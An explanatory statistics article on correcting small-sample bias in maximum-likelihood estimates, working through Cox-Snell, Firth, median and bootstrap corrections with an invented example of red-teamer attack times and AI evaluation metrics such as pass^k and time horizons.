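# Bias correction of maximum-likelihood estimates in small AI capability and red-team evaluations

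## Why can a maximum-likelihood estimate be wrong on average?

Maximum likelihood is the default method for estimating the unknown numbers in a statistical model. It picks the values under which the observed data are most probable. With plenty of data, few methods do better, but with few observations its estimates can be too high or too low on average. Statisticians call this systematic error bias, as distinct from random error. The two main ways to reduce it are to subtract a bias estimate calculated from an analytic formula, or to simulate new datasets from the fitted model and see how far off the estimates tend to be (the parametric bootstrap).

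Many evaluations of AI systems are small enough for this bias to matter. In the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), most tasks got ten attempts per model. METR, a research non-profit, rates software tasks by how long they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of timed human attempts at about four per task. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), there is virtually no guidance on which confidence intervals or significance tests suit evaluations with fewer than a hundred observations.

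### From five attack times to an estimate

In an invented example, five red-teamers (people who attack an AI system to find its weaknesses) work separately on the same system, and each stops at the first successful attack. They take 1, 2, 3, 6 and 18 hours. A simple model assumes that success arrives at a constant rate of λ per hour, no matter how long the person has already been trying. The times then follow an exponential distribution, with probability density λe^(−λt) at time t and an average of 1/λ hours.

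The likelihood of a candidate value of λ is the density that the model assigns to the observed data under that value. Because the five times are independent, their densities multiply:

L(λ) = λe^(−λ) · λe^(−2λ) · λe^(−3λ) · λe^(−6λ) · λe^(−18λ) = λ⁵e^(−30λ)

L is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ at λ = 0.1 and about 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ at λ = 0.3. It peaks between them, where the slope of the logarithm of L, 5/λ − 30, equals zero. So the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) of the rate is 5/30, or about 0.167 successes per hour. For n times, the same steps give n divided by their sum, which is one over the sample mean. The number 0.167 is an estimate, while bias is a property of the estimator, which is the rule "divide the number of times by their sum".

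The MLE of the average time follows directly from the MLE of λ. Kosmidis (2018), in *Bias in parametric estimation*, a review of the field, notes that the MLE of any one-to-one function of a parameter is that function of the parameter's MLE. The average time is 1/λ, so its MLE is 1/0.167 = 6 hours, the ordinary average of the five times. This rule is convenient, but it can produce MLEs that are wrong on average, because an estimate that is right on average may no longer be so after it is transformed.

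### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Suppose new groups of five red-teamers repeated the exercise on the same system indefinitely, each producing its own estimate, while the true λ stayed fixed. The bias of the estimator is the average of these estimates minus the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance of the estimates from the true value, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

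An unbiased estimator can still be a poor one. Kosmidis gives the example of an estimator that uses only the first observation. For the attack times, it would estimate the average as 1 hour. This estimator is unbiased because the first time comes from the same distribution as the others, but its variance is five times that of the sample mean.

Under certain technical conditions, including that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, the bias of an MLE normally shrinks in proportion to 1/n (Kosmidis; Mazucheli, Menezes and Nadarajah, 2017, *mle.tools*). The standard error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the sample therefore cuts the bias to a quarter but the standard error only to a half, so in a large sample the bias is negligible compared with the standard error. In an example from *mle.tools* with a moderate sample of 30 observations from a skewed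 distribution, an estimate of 11.18 has an estimated bias of 0.37 and a standard error of 2.04.

Whether a sample is small depends on how many parameters the model estimates from it. Kosmidis fitted a model with 12 parameters to 32 measurements of gasoline yield. One of the 12 was a precision parameter, which describes how tightly the data cluster around the fitted values, and its MLE was about 440. Kosmidis then simulated 50,000 datasets from the fitted model and re-estimated all the parameters on each. The precision estimates were about 300 too high on average, while the estimates of the other 11 parameters showed almost no bias. But overstated precision makes standard errors too small, so the nominal 95% confidence intervals for those 11 parameters contained the true value only about 87% of the time.

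### Averages and curved functions of averages

A sample mean is unbiased whatever the shape of the data, although skewed data make it noisier. Bias arises when the quantity being estimated is a curved function of the mean.

Suppose, for example, that the true average time is 10 hours, so the true rate is 0.1 per hour, and that the sample mean is equally likely to be 4 or 16 hours. The sample mean is right on average, but the estimated rates are 1/4 = 0.25 and 1/16 = 0.0625, which average 0.156. The low sample mean gives a rate that is 0.15 too high, while the high one gives a rate that is less than 0.04 too low.

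The same reasoning works for any smooth function g. Write x̄ for the sample mean and μ for the true mean, and expand g around μ:

g(x̄) ≈ g(μ) + g′(μ)(x̄ − μ) + ½ g″(μ)(x̄ − μ)²

Now average over repeated samples. The middle term vanishes because x̄ is unbiased, and the average of (x̄ − μ)² is the variance of the mean. This leaves

bias of g(x̄) ≈ ½ g″(μ) Var(x̄)

The second derivative g″ measures curvature. If g is a straight line, g″ is zero and there is no bias. If g bends upwards, as 1/x does for positive x, the estimate is too high on average, and if g bends downwards, it is too low (the general result is Jensen's inequality). The 1/n comes from the last factor, since the variance of a mean is the variance of a single observation divided by n. Skewness also increases the bias through this factor, because a long right tail usually goes with a large variance relative to the mean.

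Bias therefore depends on the scale used to report a result. Kosmidis gives the example of the usual sample variance, which is unbiased, while its square root is a biased estimate of the standard deviation. Because the square root curve bends downwards, this estimate is too low on average.

### How far off the attack rate is

For the attack rate, g(x) = 1/x and g″(μ) = 2/μ³. An exponential distribution with mean μ has variance μ², so Var(x̄) = μ²/n. The bias is then approximately ½ · (2/μ³) · (μ²/n) = 1/(nμ) = λ/n, which is 20% of the true rate λ when n = 5.

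An exact answer is available too. The total S of n independent exponential times has the density λⁿsⁿ⁻¹e^(−λs)/(n − 1)!, known as a gamma distribution. To average 1/S, multiply this density by 1/s and integrate over all positive s:

E[1/S] = λⁿ/(n − 1)! · ∫ sⁿ⁻² e^(−λs) ds = λⁿ/(n − 1)! · (n − 2)!/λⁿ⁻¹ = λ/(n − 1)

The MLE, n/S, has expectation nλ/(n − 1). With five times, this is 1.25λ, or 25% too high. The curvature approximation gave 20% because it drops the terms in 1/n² and higher powers, which add the other 5 percentage points at n = 5. The average time of 6 hours, from the same data and model, is unbiased.

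The exact standard error is nλ/((n − 1)√(n − 2)), which allows a comparison at several sample sizes:

| Number of times, n | Bias of the rate (% of λ) | Standard error (% of λ) | Bias ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 72 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 11 | 39 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 25 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.10 |

Even at n = 5, most of the error is noise, and squared bias makes up only about 11% of the MSE. A typical sample overshoots by less than the 25% average, and only about 56% of samples overshoot at all. The average is high because the overestimates tend to be larger than the underestimates. About 11% of samples give more than double the true rate, while only about 3% give less than half of it.

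Bias is the smaller part of the error, but it matters mainly because averaging many estimates reduces the noise without reducing the bias. Suppose an evaluator estimates rates for twenty systems from five observed times each, and the true rates all equal λ. The average of the twenty estimates has a standard error of about 16% of λ, but its expected value is still 25% too high.

### Which AI evaluation results are exposed

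If an AI system solves a task in s of n trials, with n fixed in advance, the observed success rate s/n is unbiased because it is the mean of n zeros and ones. Quantities computed from that rate can still be biased. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) considers pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts at a task succeed. For a task with success rate p, this is p to the power k, which curves upwards when k is above 1, so substituting the observed rate for p gives an estimate that is too high on average. With p = 0.5, five trials and k = 2, the true value is 0.25 and the average estimate is 0.30. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) curves the other way, so its estimate is too low on average.

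Tironi and colleagues also measured the size of this effect on real benchmarks by extrapolating from five trials per task to k = 60 and comparing the results with references based on 80 trials. On a set of 3,600 science questions, the plug-in estimates were off by nearly 14 percentage points on average across pass^k and a summary of pass@k. With that many questions, most of the random noise should have cancelled, so bias is the likelier explanation for such a large error. Even a very large benchmark can have a small-sample problem if the curved function is applied separately to each task's few trials.

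The other exposed quantities are positive numbers with no upper limit and, usually, a long right tail. The most familiar are human completion times. The tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) take people from 1 second to 30 hours. Times also vary widely between people doing the same work. On one set of software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers. METR combines the successful timings for a task by their geometric mean, which means averaging the logarithms and then exponentiating the result. Because the exponential function is curved, this last step introduces an upward bias. If the natural logarithms of the times were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the geometric mean of four timings would be about 13% above its true value on average. However, METR's model then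 takes the logarithm of the geometric mean, and this particular bias disappears on the log scale.

Data on times to a first successful attack resemble the invented example, but are often even sparser. AISI reports that experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak (an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request) for one system, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. If these two times were single draws from the same exponential distribution, they would still differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one pair in twenty. The stronger evidence for a real improvement is that a publicly known weakness was enough for the first system, while the second required a new attack. Neither time can be usefully converted into a rate per hour, because the MLE of an exponential rate has an infinite expectation when n = 1.

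Cost per success also contains this reciprocal. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, since a system with success rate p needs 1/p independent attempts on average to succeed once. The curvature formula gives a relative bias of roughly (1 − p)/(np), which is 23% for p = 0.3 and ten trials. This understates the bias, because about 3% of such ten-trial samples contain no success, which makes the estimated cost infinite and the estimator's average infinite too. Red-teaming results also come in this form. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranked four models by what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. Two were jailbroken for under 300 dollars each, and the other two withstood the attacks, which at best sets a lower limit on the cost of jailbreaking them.

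Odds, p/(1 − p), also curve upwards and grow without limit as p approaches 1. AISI found that non-experts using AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The interval extends 3.2 above the estimate and 1.9 below it, but each limit differs from the estimate by a factor of about 1.7. This suggests that the interval was calculated on the log scale, where estimates of this kind are usually less skewed. METR's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that an AI system is predicted to solve half the time. It is calculated by raising 2 to the ratio of two estimated coefficients, and both the ratio and the exponential are curved.

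## How do analytic bias corrections work?

The bias of the estimated attack rate was easy to find because the estimate is one over a sample mean. Many MLEs have no such closed form, so a computer has to search for the peak of the likelihood. In 1968 David Cox and Joyce Snell published a formula for first-order bias that also works for these MLEs, because it uses only the derivatives of the log-likelihood. The Cox-Snell correction subtracts this bias from the MLE. In 1993 David Firth proposed changing the equation that defines the estimate instead.

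### Why a lopsided likelihood moves its own peak

The log-likelihood of a single parameter θ is ℓ(θ). Its slope, the first derivative ℓ′, is called the score. The score is zero at the MLE. At the true θ, it is rarely zero in any one sample but averages zero over repeated samples. The second derivative, ℓ″, measures how sharply the log-likelihood bends. The information, I, is minus the expected value of ℓ″, so a sharp peak means high information. The variance of the MLE is approximately 1/I. The third derivative, ℓ‴, measures how the bend changes from one side of the peak to the other.

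For n exponential times with total S, these are

ℓ = n log λ − λS, ℓ′ = n/λ − S, ℓ″ = −n/λ², ℓ‴ = 2n/λ³

so I = n/λ². The third derivative is positive, which means that the log-likelihood falls steeply to the left of its peak and gently to the right.

This shape explains why, in the earlier example, a sample mean of 4 hours moved the estimated rate further than one of 16 hours did. Equal errors in the total shift the score curve up or down by the same amount. But the curve flattens as λ grows, so an upward shift moves the point where it crosses zero further to the right than an equal downward shift moves it to the left.

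### The Cox-Snell formula for one parameter

The formula comes from expanding the score around the true θ and using the fact that it is zero at the MLE, θ̂:

0 = ℓ′(θ̂) ≈ ℓ′(θ) + ℓ″(θ)(θ̂ − θ) + ½ ℓ‴(θ)(θ̂ − θ)²

Now average each term over repeated samples. The first term vanishes. The last is about ½E[ℓ‴]/I, because the average squared error of the MLE is about 1/I. The middle term has two parts. One is −I times the bias. The other appears when ℓ″ varies from sample to sample along with θ̂, and it equals about E[ℓ″ℓ′]/I, because θ̂ − θ is roughly ℓ′/I. Solving for the bias gives

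bias of θ̂ ≈ (½E[ℓ‴] + E[ℓ″ℓ′]) / I²

For the attack rate, ℓ″ does not depend on the data, so E[ℓ″ℓ′] is zero. The bias is then ½ · (2n/λ³) · (λ²/n)² = λ/n, which matches the result from the curvature argument.

The true λ is unknown, so the correction uses the MLE in its place. The five attack times give an estimated bias of 0.167/5 = 0.033 and a corrected rate of 0.133 per hour. In general, the corrected rate is (n − 1)/S, here 4/30.

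This estimator is exactly unbiased, since 1/S averages λ/(n − 1). At n = 5, the true bias is 25% of λ. The formula gives a bias of 20% of λ, but λ is estimated by the MLE, which averages 1.25λ, so the average correction is also 25% of λ. The match is exact only in special models like this one, and normally a bias proportional to 1/n² remains. Here the correction also multiplies every estimate by 0.8, which reduces the standard error from 72% to 58% of λ.

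With only one observed time, though, the corrected rate is zero, which is absurd after a successful attack. This is a reason not to use the formula on one or two observations.

When ℓ″ does not depend on the data, the formula simplifies to −I′/(2I²), where I′ is the rate at which the information I changes with the parameter. *Hot on the trail of Warm* (2020), a post from the makers of dexter, a package for analysing test scores, applies this version to estimates of a person's ability. The first-order bias is zero at the ability level where the test is most informative, because I′ is zero at a maximum.

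### Several parameters

With p parameters, the information becomes a p × p matrix, K, whose entries are minus the expected second derivatives. Write vᵢⱼ for the entries of its inverse, κᵢⱼₗ for the expected third derivative with respect to parameters i, j and l, and κᵢⱼ,ₗ for the expected product of the second derivative in i and j with the first derivative in l. The Cox-Snell formula for the bias of parameter s is

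bias of θ̂ₛ ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₗ vₛᵢ vⱼₗ (½κᵢⱼₗ + κᵢⱼ,ₗ)

Because of the sums, a lopsided likelihood in one parameter can bias the estimates of the others. When p = 1, the expression reduces to the formula above.

The products κᵢⱼ,ₗ are often the hardest part to calculate. Gauss Cordeiro and Ruben Klein removed them in 1994 by noting that the rate of change of κᵢⱼ (the expected second derivative) with respect to θₗ equals κᵢⱼₗ + κᵢⱼ,ₗ. The bracket then becomes ∂κᵢⱼ/∂θₗ − ½κᵢⱼₗ. For each parameter l, these values form a p × p matrix A⁽ˡ⁾. Placing the p matrices side by side gives a single matrix A, and the biases of all the parameters are

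bias of θ̂ ≈ K⁻¹ A vec(K⁻¹)

where vec stacks the columns of a matrix into one long column. As Giles and Feng (2009), in *Bias of the Maximum Likelihood Estimators of the Two-Parameter Gamma Distribution Revisited*, point out, this works even when only a numerical search can find the MLE.

### What the formula assumes

Cox and Snell derived their result for independent observations, which need not have identical distributions. It therefore covers red-teamers with different levels of experience if the model describes how experience affects the rate. The log-likelihood must have derivatives up to the third order, and the expected values of those derivatives must grow in proportion to n. The range of possible data must not depend on the parameters. A model with an unknown minimum attack time violates this last condition, and its likelihood peaks at a cutoff, the shortest observed time, where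 the slope is not zero.

In *Bias correction in ARMA models*, Cordeiro and Klein (1994) observed that the formula also holds for dependent data and applied it to time series, where each value depends on earlier ones. The expansion of the score doesn't require the log-likelihood to be a sum over independent observations. But when the data are dependent, every expected value in the formula must be computed from a joint likelihood that models the dependence correctly.

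Treating dependent records as independent can make the correction too small. As an extreme example, suppose an evaluator records each of the five attack times twice and treats the ten records as independent. The MLE is still 10/60 = 0.167, but the formula now subtracts a tenth of it instead of a fifth, giving 0.15 instead of 0.133. A fifth is correct because the correct joint likelihood contains only five separate times. Repeated attacks by one tester are a milder form of the same problem.

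### Firth's method

Firth's method adds a term to the score and solves the new equation:

ℓ′(θ) − I(θ)b(θ) = 0

where b(θ) is the first-order bias from the Cox-Snell formula. Since the score falls with a slope of about −I near its peak, subtracting I·b moves the solution down by about b. For the attack rate, I·b = (n/λ²)(λ/n) = 1/λ. The equation becomes (n − 1)/λ − S = 0, and its solution is again (n − 1)/S = 4/30 = 0.133.

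The two methods usually give slightly different estimates. Kosmidis and Firth (2010), in *A generic algorithm for reducing bias in parametric estimation*, related them through an algorithm that repeatedly takes a step towards the MLE and subtracts the bias calculated at the current estimate. Starting from the MLE, the first step gives the Cox-Snell correction, and repeating until the estimate converges gives Firth's estimate. For the attack rate, the first step gives 0.133 and later steps do not change it. In the gasoline model with 12 parameters, the Cox-Snell correction lowers the precision estimate from 440.3 to 261.2, and Firth's method lowers it to 261.0. Either correction raises the standard errors of the other parameters by about 30%.

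For some models, Firth's method simplifies to multiplying the likelihood by the Jeffreys prior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a distribution that expresses what is known about a parameter before seeing the data. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the information (with several parameters, of its determinant). Firth, in *Bias reduction, the Jeffreys prior and GLIM*, showed that this multiplication removes the first-order bias in full exponential families. These are models whose log-likelihood, apart from terms that do not involve the parameters, is the natural parameters times summaries of the data, minus a function of the parameters.

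The exponential distribution is one of them, with natural parameter −λ. The Jeffreys prior for λ is proportional to 1/λ, so multiplying the likelihood λ⁵e^(−30λ) by it gives λ⁴e^(−30λ), which peaks at λ = 4/30.

This shortcut requires the natural parameter, which the mean time μ is not. The Jeffreys prior for μ is proportional to 1/μ, and its product with the likelihood peaks at 30/6 = 5 hours. That estimator is 17% too low on average, whereas the MLE, which gives 6 hours here, is unbiased. Firth's equation itself leaves the MLE unchanged because b(μ) is zero.

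Firth's method never uses the MLE, which helps in practice when the MLE is infinite, as it is for the log-odds of success when a system fails every trial. It often gives a finite estimate in such cases, whereas the Cox-Snell correction cannot make an infinite estimate finite.

Algebra errors can be serious in both methods. Kosmidis and Firth found two published papers on the type of model used in the gasoline example that had reversed the sign of Firth's adjustment, which roughly doubled the bias instead of removing it. For the attack rate, the same mistake would give an estimate of 6/30 = 0.2, and the estimator would be 50% too high on average. Kosmidis and Firth also describe a useful check, in which one simulates larger and larger samples to see whether n times the observed bias settles at the value from the formula.

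### Gamma and Weibull times

The exponential model's constant rate of success is often unrealistic. The gamma and Weibull distributions let the rate change over time by adding a second parameter, the shape. Both reduce to the exponential distribution when the shape is 1. Success becomes more likely per hour as time goes on if the shape is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1, which also gives the distribution a longer right tail.

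For a gamma distribution with shape α and scale β, the mean is αβ. Write ψ′ and ψ″ for the second and third derivatives of the logarithm of the gamma function, which statistical software supplies. The matrices in the Cordeiro-Klein formula are, with rows separated by semicolons,

K = n [ψ′(α), 1/β; 1/β, α/β²]

A⁽¹⁾ = n [−½ψ″(α), 0; 0, −3/(2β²)]

A⁽²⁾ = n [0, 1/(2β²); 1/(2β²), 0]

Multiplying them out gives the formulas that Giles and Feng report:

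bias of α̂ ≈ {α[ψ′(α) − αψ″(α)] − 2} / {2n[αψ′(α) − 1]²}

bias of β̂ ≈ β[ψ′(α) + αψ″(α)] / {2n[αψ′(α) − 1]²}

The shape estimate is too high on average and the scale estimate is too low. For shapes between 0.5 and 3, the first formula gives a shape bias between 2.2α/n and 2.8α/n. With ten observed times and a true shape of 1, the shape estimate is about 25% too high on average and the scale estimate about 9% too low.

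Fitting a gamma distribution to the five attack times gives a shape of 1.14 and a scale of 5.2 hours, which the formulas correct to 0.57 and 6.2 hours. Before correction, the hourly chance of success appears to rise slightly as an attack continues, but after correction it appears to become much lower. Five attack times are too few to tell which is true, because the standard error of the shape is about 0.65, larger than the correction. With even less data, the formula can give impossible results. For example, two attack times with an estimated shape of 1 would give a corrected shape of −0.23, but a shape must be positive.

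The Weibull distribution has a simpler formula. With shape k and scale η, its density is (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1) e^(−(t/η)^k). Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Weibull Distribution with Reduced Bias*, derived

bias of k̂ ≈ 18(π² − 2ζ(3))/π⁴ · k/n ≈ 1.38k/n

where ζ(3) is about 1.202. The correction multiplies the estimated shape by 1 − 1.38/n, or 0.86 for ten times and 0.72 for five. In their simulations with ten times and a true shape of 1, it reduced the average error from 0.170 to 0.009.

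Makalic and Schmidt give the bias of the estimated scale η as η(0.554/k² − 0.370/k)/n, where k is the shape and n is the number of observed times. With ten observed times, the bias is about 2% of the scale at k = 1 but 15% at k = 0.5, where the right tail is much longer. They call this bias negligible even in small samples, but their formula supports that only when the shape is not too small.

### Correcting one quantity can bias another

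After bias correction, the estimated rate is no longer the reciprocal of the estimated mean time. The original estimate of the mean time, 6 hours, came from an unbiased estimator. Inverting the corrected rate of 0.133 per hour gives 7.5 hours instead, and estimates made this way are 25% too high on average.

Kosmidis and Firth give a formula that explains this. For a smooth function h of a parameter,

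bias of h(θ̂) ≈ b(θ)h′(θ) + ½h″(θ)/I(θ)

With h(λ) = 1/λ, the first part, which comes from the bias of the rate, is −1/(nλ), and the second, which comes from inverting the rate, is +1/(nλ). The two cancel in the uncorrected estimate, but correcting the rate removes only the first and leaves the second.

The gamma fit has the same problem. The product of its uncorrected shape and scale estimates is exactly 6 hours, the sample mean, but the product of the corrected estimates is about 3.5 hours. An evaluator should therefore decide which quantity to report, then apply the formula to that quantity.

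Kosmidis and Firth suggest correcting on a scale where the estimates are roughly symmetric, often the log scale for positive parameters. The first-order bias of log λ̂ is 1/(2n), or 0.1 with five recorded times. Subtracting 0.1 from log λ̂ and exponentiating gives a rate of 0.151. The estimate of log λ is then nearly unbiased, but the estimates of the rate and the mean time are not.

### Median bias reduction

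Another response is to aim for a median-unbiased estimator, one that is equally likely to be too high or too low. This property is preserved under any increasing or decreasing transformation, because a rate that is too high always corresponds to a mean time that is too low. Kenne Pagui, Salvan and Sartori (2016), in *Median bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates*, achieve it approximately by adding E[(ℓ′)³]/(6I) to the score. Firth's corresponding term is (E[(ℓ′)³] + E[ℓ′ℓ″])/(2I).

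For the attack rate, the median adjustment is a third of Firth's, and the estimate becomes (n − ⅓)/S = 0.156 per hour. Exact calculations for n = 5 show how the options compare:

| Correction | Rate per hour | Average error of the rate | Mean time (hours) | Average error of the mean time | Samples with the rate too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | +25% | 6.0 | 0% | 56% |
| Mean bias of the rate | 0.133 | 0% | 7.5 | +25% | 37% |
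| Mean bias of the log rate | 0.151 | +13% | 6.6 | +11% | 47% |
| Median bias | 0.156 | +17% | 6.4 | +7% | 50% |

The unbiased rate is too low in 63% of samples, but its less frequent overestimates are larger, so the errors average to zero. An evaluator who averages rates over many systems needs a correction with a small mean bias, but for a single system, one that is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate may be more useful.

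Median correction can produce larger errors than Firth's method. Kenne Pagui and colleagues simulated samples of 20 observations from a skewed distribution with a true shape of 5. The median method underestimated the shape in 54% of samples, compared with 93% for Firth's method, but its root mean squared error was 4.0, compared with 2.0 for Firth's.

Median correction can also give inconsistent estimates of the difference between two parameters. *Mean and median bias reduction* (2021) gives an example with two median-corrected coefficients, 6.325 and 13.321. Subtracting them gives −6.996, but applying the correction directly to the difference gives −7.227. Mean correction gives the same result either way, because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means.

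The original median method requires rewriting the model around the quantity of interest, which can take a lot of algebra. *Focused median bias reduction* (Benussi, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with an explicit formula for any smooth function of the parameters. The formula subtracts the first-order bias from the MLE and adds a sixth of the ratio of the estimator's third cumulant (a measure of skewness) to its variance. For the mean attack time, the bias is zero and the added term is 6/(3n) = 0.4, giving 6.4 hours. Inverting the median-corrected rate gives 6.43 hours, so the formula's results for the mean and the rate agree only approximately.

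The formula can overshoot when the model has many parameters relative to the amount of data. In one simulation with 128 observations of 30 variables, the MLE of a squared distance was too low in only 2% of samples, while the corrected estimate was too low in 76%. With 1,024 observations, the corrected estimate was too low in 51%.

### Software

The R package *mle.tools* automates the Cox-Snell correction. The user enters the density, its logarithm, the sample size, the MLE and the range of the data. Then coxsnell.bc() differentiates the log-density symbolically, computes the expected values by numerical integration, and returns the estimated bias and the corrected estimates. It assumes the observations are independent and identically distributed, because it multiplies the expected values for one observation by the sample size.

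Mazucheli and colleagues compared the package's output with analytic formulas for 31 distributions and found that 28 agreed. For the beta distribution, the published formula gave biases of −4.8 and −4.1 in a dataset where the package gave 0.36 and 1.33. When the team rederived the formula, it matched the package. Because published formulas can contain such errors, it is worth taking a few minutes to check them against the software.

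The R package *brglm2* offers direct subtraction, Firth's method and median bias reduction for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression (Kosmidis and Kenne Pagui, 2017, *Bias reduction in generalized linear models*). The newer *focuson* package, from Benussi and colleagues' paper, handles functions of the parameters. When the expected values are too hard to derive, it can estimate them by simulating datasets from the fitted model and averaging products of the log-likelihood's derivatives, without refitting the model to each dataset.

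## How does the parametric bootstrap correct bias?

The Cox-Snell correction needs a formula for the bias, which is very hard to derive in some models. The parametric bootstrap instead estimates the bias by simulating data from the fitted model, treating that model as the truth.

### The algorithm

1. Fit the model to the n observations to get the MLE, θ̂.
2. Simulate a new dataset of n observations from the fitted model.
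3. Calculate the MLE of the simulated dataset in exactly the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B simulated estimates, and call their average θ̄*.
5. Estimate the bias as θ̄* − θ̂ and subtract it from the MLE, which gives 2θ̂ − θ̄*.

Palm and Bayer (2017) use this method with B = 1,000 in *Bootstrap-based inferential improvements in beta autoregressive moving average model*. Their model describes proportions that change over time, and they chose simulation because the Cox-Snell algebra for this model is especially laborious.

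For the five attack times, the fitted rate is 0.167 per hour. The computer draws five exponential times with a mean of 6 hours, divides 5 by their total, and repeats. Simulation isn't really necessary here, because the average of the simulated rates approaches an exact value as B grows, nλ/(n − 1) = 1.25 × 0.167 = 0.208. Subtracting the estimated bias of 0.042 from the fitted rate gives a corrected rate of 0.125 per hour, compared with 0.133 from the Cox-Snell correction. For n times, the corrected rate is λ̂(n − 2)/(n − 1).

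### Simulating from a model or resampling the data

*Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the bootstrap in a form that needs no model. Each artificial dataset consists of n draws with replacement from the observed data, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. In a closing remark, Efron pointed out that the method also works with a parametric model, and that the only change is to draw from the fitted distribution instead.

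The five attack times allow 3,125 ordered resamples, few enough to average over all of them exactly. Their average rate is 0.216, so the corrected rate is 0.117, a little below the 0.125 from the parametric bootstrap. About a third of the resamples leave out the 18-hour attack, which makes their rates very high. Resampling also cannot produce a time longer than 18 hours, although about 5% of times are longer under the fitted exponential model. The parametric bootstrap can draw these longer times, but its correction depends on how well the exponential model describes attack times.

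Resampling can also fail in a model with many categories. In Kosmidis's gasoline example, the 32 measurements came from 10 experimental settings. A random resample would probably omit at least one setting, leaving no data to estimate its coefficient. An evaluation with a separate difficulty parameter for each task and only a few attempts per task would have the same problem.

### The bias at the wrong parameter value

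The MLE has bias B(θ) when the true parameter is θ. An evaluator would like to subtract B(θ) from the estimate, but θ is unknown, so the bootstrap subtracts B(θ̂), the bias at the fitted parameter θ̂. Efron (2003), in *Second Thoughts on the Bootstrap*, calls this substitution the plug-in principle and describes it as the method's only inference step. The correction therefore works well if B(θ̂) is close to B(θ).

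For the attack rate, the bias grows with the parameter: B(λ) = λ/(n − 1). Suppose the true rate is 0.1 per hour. With five times, the true bias is 0.025 and the MLE averages 0.125. At a rate of 0.125 the bias is 0.03125, and this is also the average amount that the bootstrap subtracts. The corrected rate then averages 0.09375, which is 6.25% too low. In general its expectation is

λ · n/(n − 1) · (n − 2)/(n − 1) = λ[1 − 1/(n − 1)²]

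The bootstrap has changed the bias from +25% to −6.25%. The remaining bias is roughly proportional to 1/n², as Kosmidis reports for bootstrap corrections in general, citing a 1988 result by Peter Hall and Michael Martin.

The parametric bootstrap computes the bias function correctly but evaluates it at an inflated estimate of λ, so it subtracts too much. The Cox-Snell correction avoids this because its formula understates the bias by just enough to offset the inflated estimate.

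Overcorrection can be much worse in models with many parameters. In the gasoline example, subtracting the simulated bias of 299.8 from the precision estimate of 440.3 leaves 140.5, just over half the 261.2 that the Cox-Snell correction gives.

A large gap between the simulated estimates and the original is a useful warning. Efron's 2003 article describes an analysis of 444 test statistics from HIV genomes that estimated the spread of the central peak at 1.20. Of 50 bootstrap estimates, 43 were above 1.20, and they averaged 1.37. Efron took this as a reason to doubt the plug-in principle and suspected that other failures are possible in models with very many parameters. *Bootstrap Inference in Nonlinear Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2026) cautions that the parametric bootstrap, like other corrections, is guaranteed to reduce bias only as the sample grows.

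### A second round of bootstrapping

The corrected estimator is itself an estimator with a bias, so a second bootstrap can estimate that bias too. For each simulated dataset, the computer fits the model, simulates further datasets from the new fit, and estimates the parameter again. If θ̄** is the average of these second-level estimates, the doubly corrected estimate is

3θ̂ − 3θ̄* + θ̄**

For the attack rate, each level multiplies the average by 1.25, so θ̄** is 0.260. The formula gives 0.500 − 0.625 + 0.260 = 0.135 per hour, and the remaining bias is +1.6%. A third round would give 0.133, with a bias of −0.4%. Each round multiplies the remaining bias by −1/(n − 1), which is −¼ here.

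A double bootstrap usually takes a lot of computation because each first-level dataset needs many second-level ones. Chang and Hall (2014), in *Double-bootstrap methods that use a single double-bootstrap simulation*, showed that one second-level dataset for each first-level dataset is enough. They tested this by resampling exponential and log-normal data to estimate curved functions of the mean. With samples of 20, the conventional method used 80,000 second-level datasets, 200 for each of 400 first-level datasets. Using only 400 second-level datasets made little difference to the estimated bias.

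The same shortcut works in the attack-rate example. Using one second-level dataset instead of an unlimited number makes the simulation error only about 30% larger and avoids most of the computation.

### Constant and linear corrections

Another approach is to study the bias function B(θ) itself. *Approximate Bias Correction in Econometrics* (MacKinnon and Smith, 1998) discusses corrections that are available whenever simulation or another method can estimate B(θ) at different parameter values.

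The ordinary bootstrap correction treats the bias as constant, at least between θ̂ and the true value. A linear correction instead simulates at two parameter values and draws a straight line through the two biases, B(θ) = a + cθ. It then looks for the corrected value θ̃ that satisfies θ̃ = θ̂ − B(θ̃), which is

θ̃ = (θ̂ − a)/(1 + c)

For the attack rate, simulations at 0.167 and 0.125 per hour would give biases of 0.042 and 0.031. The line through these two points has intercept a = 0 and slope c = 0.25, so the corrected rate is 0.167/1.25 = 0.133 per hour. This estimate is exactly unbiased, but it takes twice as much simulation as the ordinary correction.

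The corrected estimate θ̃ satisfies θ̃ + B(θ̃) = θ̂, where B is the bias, and θ̂ has expectation θ + B(θ). If B is a straight line, the expectation of θ̃ must therefore be θ. This doesn't follow when B is curved, but the correction may still be good if the curvature is slight.

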